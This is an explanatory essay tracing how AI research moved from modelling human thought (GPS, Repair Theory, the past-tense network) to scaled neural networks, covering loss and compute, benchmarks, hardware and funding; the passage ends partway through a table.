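# From Modelling the Mind to Scaling: How AI Research Changed Course and What That Means for Understanding Its Systems

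## What were the two aims of AI research, and what is meant by scale?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of computer programs that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem, designing a motor or choosing an investment. The field took shape in the 1950s with two aims. The scientific aim was to explain human thought by writing programs that reproduce it, and the practical aim was to build machines that do demanding tasks well, by whatever means work. For decades, some researchers pursued both. Today's strongest systems come mostly from the practical aim. Their developers train a general-purpose network on an enormous amount of text and other data, and have improved these systems largely by using bigger networks, more data and more computation.

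### Explaining thought and doing tasks

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) stated the scientific aim early and unusually clearly in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They wrote that a theory of problem solving should predict how a problem solver performs on specified tasks, explain which processes people use and what mechanisms carry them out, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. A person's hesitations and wrong turns are some of the best evidence a psychologist has, though an engineer has little reason to care about them.

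This kind of work is called cognitive modelling. Researchers build a program as a theory of how people think, then test it against what people do. The same three men also wrote the General Problem Solver, a program of this kind. According to *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, a set of slides on the links between AI and psychology, some early researchers took human intelligence as an inspiration without trying to model the details, while Simon and Newell saw themselves as psychologists.

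Newell's career shows how naturally one researcher could pursue both aims. *In Pursuit of Mind*, a 1992 profile in AI Magazine, quotes his account of a single lifelong quest to understand the nature of the mind. The work he lists as serving this quest includes both the close analysis of protocols (records of people thinking aloud as they solve problems) and AI systems for demanding intellectual tasks. Combining the aims was reasonable because the human mind was the only working example of general intelligence, so a good theory of it ought to also be a good design for an AI system.

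But a program can succeed at one aim and fail completely at the other, as school arithmetic shows. A calculator gives 178 for 305 − 127. A child who knows how to borrow, but has never learned what to do when the digit she needs to borrow from is 0, might leave the 0 alone and carry on as if she had borrowed. In the units column she gets 15 − 7 = 8. In the tens column she can't take 2 from 0, so she borrows from the 3 in the normal way and gets 10 − 2 = 8. That leaves 2 − 1 = 1 in the hundreds column, and she writes 188. Her mistake is systematic, so for 402 − 156 she will write 256 instead of 246.

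Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, tried to explain errors of this sort. Their group had built diagnostic programs, run thousands of students' work through them, and found that systematic errors nearly always came from "bugs", small deviations from the correct procedure. Saying that a child "has" a bug predicts both which problems she will get wrong and which wrong digits she will write. On their account, a child with a gap in her procedure reaches an impasse, a step she believes she can't carry out, and then improvises a repair so that she can keep going. They required the theory to generate all the known bugs without generating procedures so absurd that no expert would expect to see them in a child. They acknowledged inadequacies in the part of the theory that generated the incomplete procedures.

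The calculator is useless as a theory of this child because it never makes the mistakes that such a theory has to explain. A program that models her well has to print her wrong answer, 188, which makes it a bad calculator. A child who has mastered subtraction agrees with the calculator on every problem, but this is almost no evidence that the two reach their answers in the same way.

### Networks, parameters and training

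Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula built from simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The name comes from a loose analogy with brain cells, but whether the method works doesn't depend on how good the analogy is.

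Weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each of N units feeds each of M units in the next layer, that layer has about N × M weights, so a layer that connects 1,024 units to 4,096 has about 4.2 million. *Estimation*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds up the layers of the network in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. That network had 213 million parameters, while an openly released model from OpenAI has 116.8 billion.

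A language model's parameters are set by training rather than by hand, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The parameters start out random. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the model a sequence of them. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula then calculates a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers hope the model will generalise, meaning that the regularities it learns will also help it on text that was not in its training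 data.

A finite set of examples can't determine what to predict in a new case, so every learning method needs an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that make it prefer some solutions over others. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. A network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer doesn't have this assumption built in, so it has to learn the regularity from data.

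### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions. For a language model it is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

Here T is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for each of the other target tokens, then average the negative logs of these probabilities.

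Suppose a model meets three tokens and gives the true ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Token | Probability given to the true token | Negative natural log | Negative log to base 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.079 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.386 | 2 |

The loss is 1.386. Perplexity undoes the logarithm by raising e to the power of the loss, which gives 4. The perplexity is the same in any base, as long as both steps use the same one. In base 2 the loss is 2, and 2 raised to the power 2 is also 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A true token that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand adds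 6.9 to the sum. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

As Greene explains, the column in bits gives the smallest number of bits that someone with the same model would need to store the token and recover it exactly. A better predictor therefore compresses text better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* when he describes modern AI as mostly harnessing a predictor trained on a very large body of data.

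Loss figures from different models are hard to compare, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores shift with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole three-token text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or 1 in 64, which is a total loss of 6 bits. If another tokenizer cuts the same text into two longer tokens, and a second model also gives the whole text a probability of 1 in 64, the second model has predicted the text equally well. But its average loss is 3 bits per token instead of 2, and its perplexity is 8 instead of 4.

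A fair comparison needs the same text for every model, preferably text that none of them saw in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI used one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase when it published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models in November 2026. Greene instead avoids the tokenizer problem by counting bits per byte of raw text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

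### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far belongs to pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then shapes it to do tasks. Some of this is more imitation, using examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes without showing it the correct output. For example, a model might attempt the same mathematics problem many times while a program checks its final answers. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely.

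According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning also teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage.

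Loss is a good measure of how well a model predicts text but only a partial measure of what the finished system can do, so two models can have roughly the same loss and very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

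### Compute and scale

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: additions and multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. For training there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. If the model goes through its data more than once, the tokens count again on each pass.

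The 2017 transformer is a decent test of the rule. It trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. With 213 million parameters, the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives about 7 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which hold some 60 million parameters but are used for lookups that take almost no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, very close to Epoch AI's count.

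The rule needs a bigger correction for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. OpenAI's model with 116.8 billion parameters, for example, uses only 5.1 billion of them for any given token. The formula should use the smaller number, because the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

Scaling means improving a system by increasing its parameters, its training data or its compute while keeping the general method. For example, Greene ran three sizes of one family of models, Qwen3, on news articles published after the models' release. The model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits to encode each byte of text, the one with 4 billion needed 0.66 and the one with 14 billion needed 0.60. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. The larger models did better, but each improvement took several times as many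 parameters as the previous model had. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to patterns of this kind.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 each year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. The earliest entry in its table, a vision network from the University of Montreal, used 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in May 2010. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, over 280 billion times as much.

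Compute matters a great deal, but the best model is not always the one that used the most. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including those that had advanced the frontier of capability, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Some of the best models of 2026 used less compute than a model from early 2025.

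That leaves three questions. Why did a field that began partly as a science of the mind turn to general networks, data and compute? How much of what these systems can do comes from scale, and how much from better methods and post-training? What do researchers understand as a result of that turn? The last question includes whether these systems can still teach anyone something about human thought, and whether anyone can work out how they reach their answers. Brown and VanLehn could point to the missing step that made a child write 188. But Pachocki calls the training of a large predictor a "less interpretable process" than designing software piece by piece, and no engineer can tell by inspecting 116.8 billion parameters what each one is for.

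## How did AI move from modelling the mind to general methods fed by data and compute?

The change took roughly sixty years and happened one task at a time. Researchers usually started with a program based on some idea of how people do a task, and others later got better results with less of that knowledge and more computation or data. But the successful systems varied a lot in how much human knowledge they kept, and the neural networks that eventually won began partly as work in psychology.

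### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up which operations tend to remove differences of that kind. If it can't yet apply the operation it selects, its next subgoal is to reach a state where it can.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, worked through a small example from symbolic logic. The task is to turn R · (−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R using a fixed list of rewriting rules. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", − means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then", but GPS doesn't use these meanings and only matches the shapes of the expressions.

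| Current expression | Difference from the target | Rule that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R · (−P ⊃ Q) | R is on the wrong side | A · B becomes B · A |
| (−P ⊃ Q) · R | The left half has ⊃ instead of ∨ | A ⊃ B becomes −A ∨ B |
| (P ∨ Q) · R | P and Q are the wrong way round | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A |
| (Q ∨ P) · R | None | |

Each row takes several smaller steps. On the first comparison, GPS finds that both expressions have a dot, meaning "and", as their main connective and contain the same three letters, but R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A hand-written "table of connections" lists the rules that can change position. The first rule swaps the two sides of an "or", so it fails a quick check because the main connective here is "and". The next rule passes. GPS also ranks differences by how serious they are, so that it can drop a subgoal that looks no easier than the one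 it came from.

To test GPS as psychology, Newell and Simon gave people problems of the same kind, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reprints a trace of this problem from their 1972 book. In that run, GPS first tries another rule, finds that the remaining difference is no easier than the one it set out to remove, and gives up on that rule before using the one that changes ⊃ into ∨. A run that goes straight to the right rule goes on to produce the same expressions in the same order, but it doesn't predict that a person will bring up the wrong rule and then drop it.

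This test is demanding, but Newell and colleagues acknowledged in 1958 that a program of this sort describes one organism in one class of situations, and that the theorist has to modify it when either changes. A close match with one student's transcript is therefore fairly weak evidence about the next student.

GPS was also less general than its name suggests. The core of the 1963 version took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing specific to any task. The programmers had to add about 2,100 words for it to do logic, and about 900 for the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. These additions described the objects, the possible differences between them, and the operations that might remove each one. GPS was never purely a piece of psychology. The US Air Force sponsored the work, and Newell mentions better command and control systems in his preface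 as its practical use.

Writing down the knowledge a task requires is feasible for a river-crossing puzzle but much harder for medicine. Designers of expert systems, the great commercial hope of AI in the 1980s, put most of their effort into this work. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field's methods, describes how psychologists' models of memory shaped these systems. Rules linking, for example, high pallor to excess bilirubin served as long-term memory, and facts about the current patient served as short-term memory. Extracting the rules from experts could take years, and rules that made sense individually often gave bad results when combined with many others. Cyc, a project to encode common sense, had 24.5 million rules by 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* described it in 2021 as still nowhere near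 general intelligence.

### A network as a theory of the child

In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, used a small neural network to explain how children learn past tenses such as "walked" and "went". Children typically get a few common irregular verbs right at first, then start saying "comed" or "goed", and slowly recover. They also give "ricked" as the past tense of the invented verb "rick". Many linguists took this as evidence that children have learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that behaviour can follow a rule even if the mechanism producing it contains no statement of that rule. They compared this to honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other.

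Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units. Every input was connected to every output, which made 211,600 adjustable connections. Each unit stood for a sequence of three sound features. "Came", for example, turned on a unit for a stop consonant followed by a vowel and a nasal. The weights of all the connections started at zero. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the training program slightly raised the weights from the active inputs, and it lowered them after the opposite mistake.

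Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on 10 very common verbs, 8 of them irregular, for 10 passes. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 passes. Just after the new verbs were added, the network began to regularise verbs that it had been getting right, and for about 20 passes the regularised forms were stronger than the correct ones. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. This sequence looks a lot like the one children go through, and the network produced it without anyone programming in a rule.

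Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the model a "tour de force" for its explicit mechanism and precise predictions, but criticised it severely. Perhaps their most damaging objection, which Kirov and Cotterell (2018) describe in detail in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, was to the training schedule. The dip in the learning curve appeared when the experimenters suddenly added many regular verbs to the training data. Surveys of what children hear found that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs stays constant while they learn, and the words children use and understand show no early bias towards irregulars. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the sudden change as a rough approximation of the burst of growth in a young child's vocabulary, but had admitted that it was exaggerated. If the mix of verbs children hear doesn't change, the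 experimenters had more or less created the dip themselves by changing the mix in training.

Another problem was that the network recorded which triples of sounds occur in a word but not how often, so it couldn't tell apart *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"), two words of the Australian language Oykangand. It also generalised unevenly. Tested on 86 verbs it had never seen, it correctly produced "clung" and "wept", which is impressive for such a simple network. But it gave the right answer and no other for only 48 of the 72 regular verbs among them. It had no clear answer for "jump", and one of its answers for "slip" was "slept".

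Pinker and Prince saw that the dispute was about much more than verbs. If a network only implements rules, as a circuit board implements a program, then theories that explain language by rules can stay as they are. Rumelhart and McClelland made the stronger claim that the rules are an approximate description and the connections are the real explanation. A network that gets the right answers can't settle this, because either kind of network would get them.

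Later networks removed most of the engineering faults. Kirov and Cotterell trained a modern network on 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs and got 95.1% accuracy on held-out verbs. Pinker and Prince had estimated about 67% for the 1986 model. The test sets differ, but the improvement is large. The network's mistakes on held-out irregular verbs were ones a child might make, such as "throwed".

Networks seem to have become far better at inflecting verbs without becoming clearly better theories of how people inflect them. Kirov and Cotterell reported that their network's preferences for invented verbs matched people's better than those of a rule-based program. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that the match varied from one training run to the next. When they averaged over runs, the older rule-based model fitted people better. Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026),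 in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, tested five small transformers on a Spanish pattern in which "I put" (*pongo*) shares its irregular stem with all the subjunctive forms (*ponga*, *pongas*) but not with the other ordinary present forms (*pones*, *pone*). With invented verbs, people mostly extended the special stem to the "I" form. The networks that had best learned the pattern instead extended the stem to the subjunctives. Each of these networks had trained on only 232 verbs, so the result is weak evidence about today's large language models.

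### Chess

Chess has an undisputed measure of success, so a program can be judged by how well it plays, however plausible the account of how it thinks. Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a chess program. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) places it in the first burst of Newell's work on understanding the mind through computer simulation. At each turn, the program considered only the few moves that served a goal such as the safety of the king, much as a human player might.

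The rival approach is for the program to search nearly every legal move, every reply to it, every reply to that, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than another already examined.

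Even with ideal pruning, looking further ahead in chess takes much more computation. A position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and each extra half-move (a move by one player) multiplies the work by roughly the square root of that, or nearly 6. Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searched around 700,000 positions a second. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, averaged 200 million, with 16 chess chips on each of the 30 nodes of a supercomputer, according to slides from the processor conference Hot Chips. By this arithmetic, a machine almost 300 times as fast can search about three half-moves further in the same time. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

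IBM's Deep Blue used a great deal of grandmasters' chess knowledge, although it had no theory of how they think. The design slides rank chip speed as "secondary". The designers cared more about fitting everything onto one chip, including every evaluation term they could find in chess books, further terms for the known weaknesses of computer players, and a way to attach extra hardware if new weaknesses turned up. Even so, people often describe Deep Blue's success as a victory of brute force over knowledge, and Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* uses it as an example, alongside the later Go programs.

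### Speech, translation and more text

Researchers on speech and language went further and stopped writing down much of the knowledge their programs used. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasised knowledge. To parse both "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" correctly, for example, a program seems to need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. In the 1970s the US defence research agency ARPA ran a speech recognition programme as part of its AI work, and its researchers likewise tried to combine knowledge of sounds, grammar and subject matter.

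Fred Jelinek's group at IBM took a different route in the same decade. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a history column, repeats his notorious joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group's method treats recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recording, choose the word sequence W that maximises

P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose someone says "she bought some ice cream", but the sound fits "I scream" slightly better, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4 for "ice cream". If the ending "ice cream" has a probability of 0.01 in that context and "I scream" only 0.00001, the products are 0.004 for "ice cream" and 0.000005 for "I scream". The program therefore picks "ice cream", without needing any information about what ice cream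 is.

P(W) comes from statistics on which words follow which in a large body of text. This is a language model in the modern sense, and one could score it with the same loss. In the 1970s, enough text was hard to find. The group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, programs of this kind ran on home computers.

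IBM worked on speech recognition because it was losing business to smaller computers and hoped the technology would create demand for powerful mainframes. It didn't think of this work as AI. A good part of the method behind today's AI therefore came from people who were not trying to model a mind and did not claim to be.

Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM applied the idea to translation in the late 1980s. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E). It estimated P(F | E) from sentences paired with their human translations, mostly in the records of the Canadian parliament, and P(E) from English text alone. A historian's account in Communications of the ACM describes the results as "equally spectacular", which is a judgment rather than a measurement. By about 1992, statistical methods had also replaced hand-written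 rules as the mainstream approach to parsing.

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how accuracy changed as learning methods were given more text. They trained several methods to choose between words that people mix up, such as "to", "too" and "two", using up to a billion words when researchers typically used about a million. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. A method that did badly with a million words did better with a billion than any of the methods had done with a million.

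Their task suited this approach unusually well because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. If the writer used "too", then "too" is correct, so nobody has to label the data.

### Vision

Photographs don't come with answers in this way. For a long time, researchers also designed the features a vision program used, such as particular kinds of edge or texture, and the algorithm learned only how to combine them.

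Neural networks could learn the features too, but they had been out of favour for years. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, which had a 400-pixel camera as a crude retina and 512 adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with one layer of weights can recognise, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. They survived in psychology, among other fields. In the same year as the past-tense model, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation. Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 its networks were reading cheques commercially.

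The decisive result came from ImageNet, a contest in which entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with more than a million labelled examples available. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, a network by Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky, had an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained it on graphics chips made for video games. IEEE Spectrum reports that almost everyone in the next year's contest used neural networks, and that by 2017 many entries had an error rate of about 5%.

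The contest compared complete systems, so we can't tell from its results how much of the eleven-point lead came from the chips, the labelled data or the design of the network. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type whose built-in assumptions came partly from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a forerunner of these networks around 1980, based on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats.

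### One objective for every language task

AlexNet learned its own features, but it did only one task. A team building systems to translate, summarise and answer questions needed a different dataset for each task, and usually a different model design. OpenAI's GPT models removed most of this need in three steps.

GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters. OpenAI pretrained it on a large collection of books, then trained it further on labelled examples, separately for each task. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on millions of web pages. OpenAI tested it on tasks without further training by writing the text so that the answer would be a natural continuation. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. The results were often poor, but it was notable that the method worked at all.

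GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1, and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 30,000 times what it gives for the original 2017 transformer. When a user put a few worked examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, the model would often complete the new case correctly without any change to its parameters.

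The objective throughout was to predict the next token, which is essentially what P(W) does in Jelinek's formula. IBM's model used very short stretches of preceding text to help a speech recogniser choose between candidates. GPT-3 could use about 2,000 tokens of context, and the predictor was now the whole system. Such models also began to correctly interpret the kind of sentence that had persuaded earlier researchers to write down knowledge for machines to use. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small". Early versions of ChatGPT took "it" to mean the trophy, but later versions correctly chose the suitcase, even though no one had added a rule about suitcases.

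### What carried on from psychology

Some ideas about minds survived in the systems that replaced cognitive models. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, trace reinforcement learning to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning by reward and punishment without reference to the mind's inner workings. That parallel is close. They also connect deep learning to the cognitive psychology that followed, which is a looser claim about layered networks in general but holds for Rumelhart, who was a cognitive psychologist.

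Cognitive modelling also continued. Newell spent much of his last decade on Soar, a single architecture meant to cover all of cognition. When Soar has no rule that settles what to do next, it reaches an impasse, sets up a subgoal to resolve it, and stores the result as a new rule. In *Tower-Noticing Triggers Strategy-Change in the Tower of Hanoi*, Ruiz and Newell (1989) used Soar to model people who change strategy partway through a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

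John Anderson's ACT theories also grew out of Newell and Simon's work. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of human cognition, but thought it didn't explain why people's behaviour varies or why they improve with practice. To explain both, his ACT* theory gave each rule a strength. Researchers still use its successor, ACT-R, to predict how long people take over a task and what mistakes they make.

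## Why did the whole field follow?

By the late 2010s, researchers in speech, vision and language had mostly converged on training larger networks on more data. One explanation is that large networks scored higher than other methods on the tests of the day, and people who want good results copy whoever is getting them. But those scores also depended on which tests people chose, which chips they built and which experiments they funded. If those choices favoured large networks, scaling may have crowded out methods that would have done as well with the same support.

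### One test, one score

For decades, the field's main American funder, the defence agency ARPA (later renamed DARPA), had no good way of telling whether the research was going well. Koch and Peterson (2024) tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using 45 interviews, archives and a set of 90,000 papers. ARPA preferred to fund people rather than projects, starting with a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963. In the 1980s, its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grant holders gave talks. The researchers couldn't settle which work was good either, because they disagreed about whether a good theory should resemble the mind, resemble the brain or follow formal logic.

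In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a contest instead. The contest became the model for the modern benchmark, which has four parts according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025): a prediction task, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. For speech recognition, the metric was the share of words a program transcribed correctly from recordings it had not processed before. The winner got the grant, but every entrant had to share its methods.

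The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states, and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce each sound. BBN's model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but people could see which program got more words right without accepting a theory of language.

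Benchmark scores are very convenient for funders and reviewers. A researcher interviewed by AIhub guessed that perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a given paper in detail, while a benchmark score makes its contribution clear to everyone else.

A single accuracy score also leaves out how much data and computation a method needed. Suppose one method gets 90% of cases right after training on 1,000 examples, and another gets 92% after training on a million. A leaderboard puts the second method first. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which would show that the first method learns far more from each example. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced these plots. Because a ranking by accuracy ignores data and computation, it gives a big advantage to methods that can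 turn huge amounts of both into a little more accuracy. The safest plan for a researcher who needs a publication is to make a small improvement to the current best system.

Koch and Peterson searched papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading venues for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast new papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning began increasing rapidly in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as a symbiosis. Large networks are unusually good at the one thing benchmarks measure, and so opaque that they are hard to judge in any other way.

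But these curves would look much the same if deep learning had simply been better. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that benchmarks helped overcome a stigma around deep learning. Without striking results on a test that everyone understood, he says, the community might have taken many more years to embrace it. The hidden Markov models fit his account well, since experts at the time looked down on them too. DARPA also did not impose every benchmark. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, credits a graduate student, David Aha, with creating the UCI repository, which let anyone download many datasets.

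Wilson's reading holds up better for large wins than for small ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of benchmark-centred research, describes a "benchmark lottery", in which a method's lead often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Random variation between training runs can also be larger than a reported gain. These are good reasons to distrust a lead of half a point, but they can't explain AlexNet's lead of eleven points in 2012. The more serious worry is that the tests left out data use, computation and ease of explanation. Deep learning did win on accuracy, but researchers might have kept working on more of the other methods if the field had scored those qualities too.

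### The chips on sale

A method can also win because it happens to suit the available computers. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. Her main example is deep networks. Researchers had backpropagation, convolutional networks and a way to combine the two by 1989, but deep networks weren't widely accepted until more than twenty years later. Hooker attributes the delay largely to hardware.

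Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights, and within a layer none of these multiplications depends on the result of another. The general-purpose processors (CPUs) of the time were poorly suited to this because they handled instructions largely one after another and repeatedly moved numbers to and from memory through a single channel. Graphics chips (GPUs) do many simple multiplications at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could pick out cats in images, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

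Software also mattered, and for a long time it favoured symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Symbolic AI therefore benefited from tools that happened to suit it, as neural networks may have done later.

Hooker worries that new ideas now face the same problem. One example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but very badly on GPUs and on the specialised chips that companies have built for ordinary neural networks. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars, so hardly anyone will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion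 models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Developers could neglect these models because chips are optimised for transformers, even if diffusion models would be better in the long run.

Someone who thinks results explain everything can reasonably reply that if cheap hardware for parallel arithmetic is available, being able to use it is a real merit in a method. Nobody designed graphics chips to help neural networks, and other methods were free to use them. But according to Koch and Peterson, those methods couldn't exploit the chips or the larger datasets to the same extent. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989, but with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000.

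*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also steer the design of hardware, and that new tools tend to follow the dominant approach. This has plainly been true since AlexNet, as companies have designed chips for deep learning because it sells. Although the 2012 result owed something to luck, the chips that came later are partly a consequence of deep learning's success.

Hooker concedes that it's hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The capsule network case shows that straying from standard designs is difficult, but not that capsule networks would outperform those designs on chips made for them.

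### Who pays

Larger networks cost more, and companies have more money than universities. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a paper in *Science* measuring the resulting shift towards companies. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that the worry about academics being priced out had come true.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
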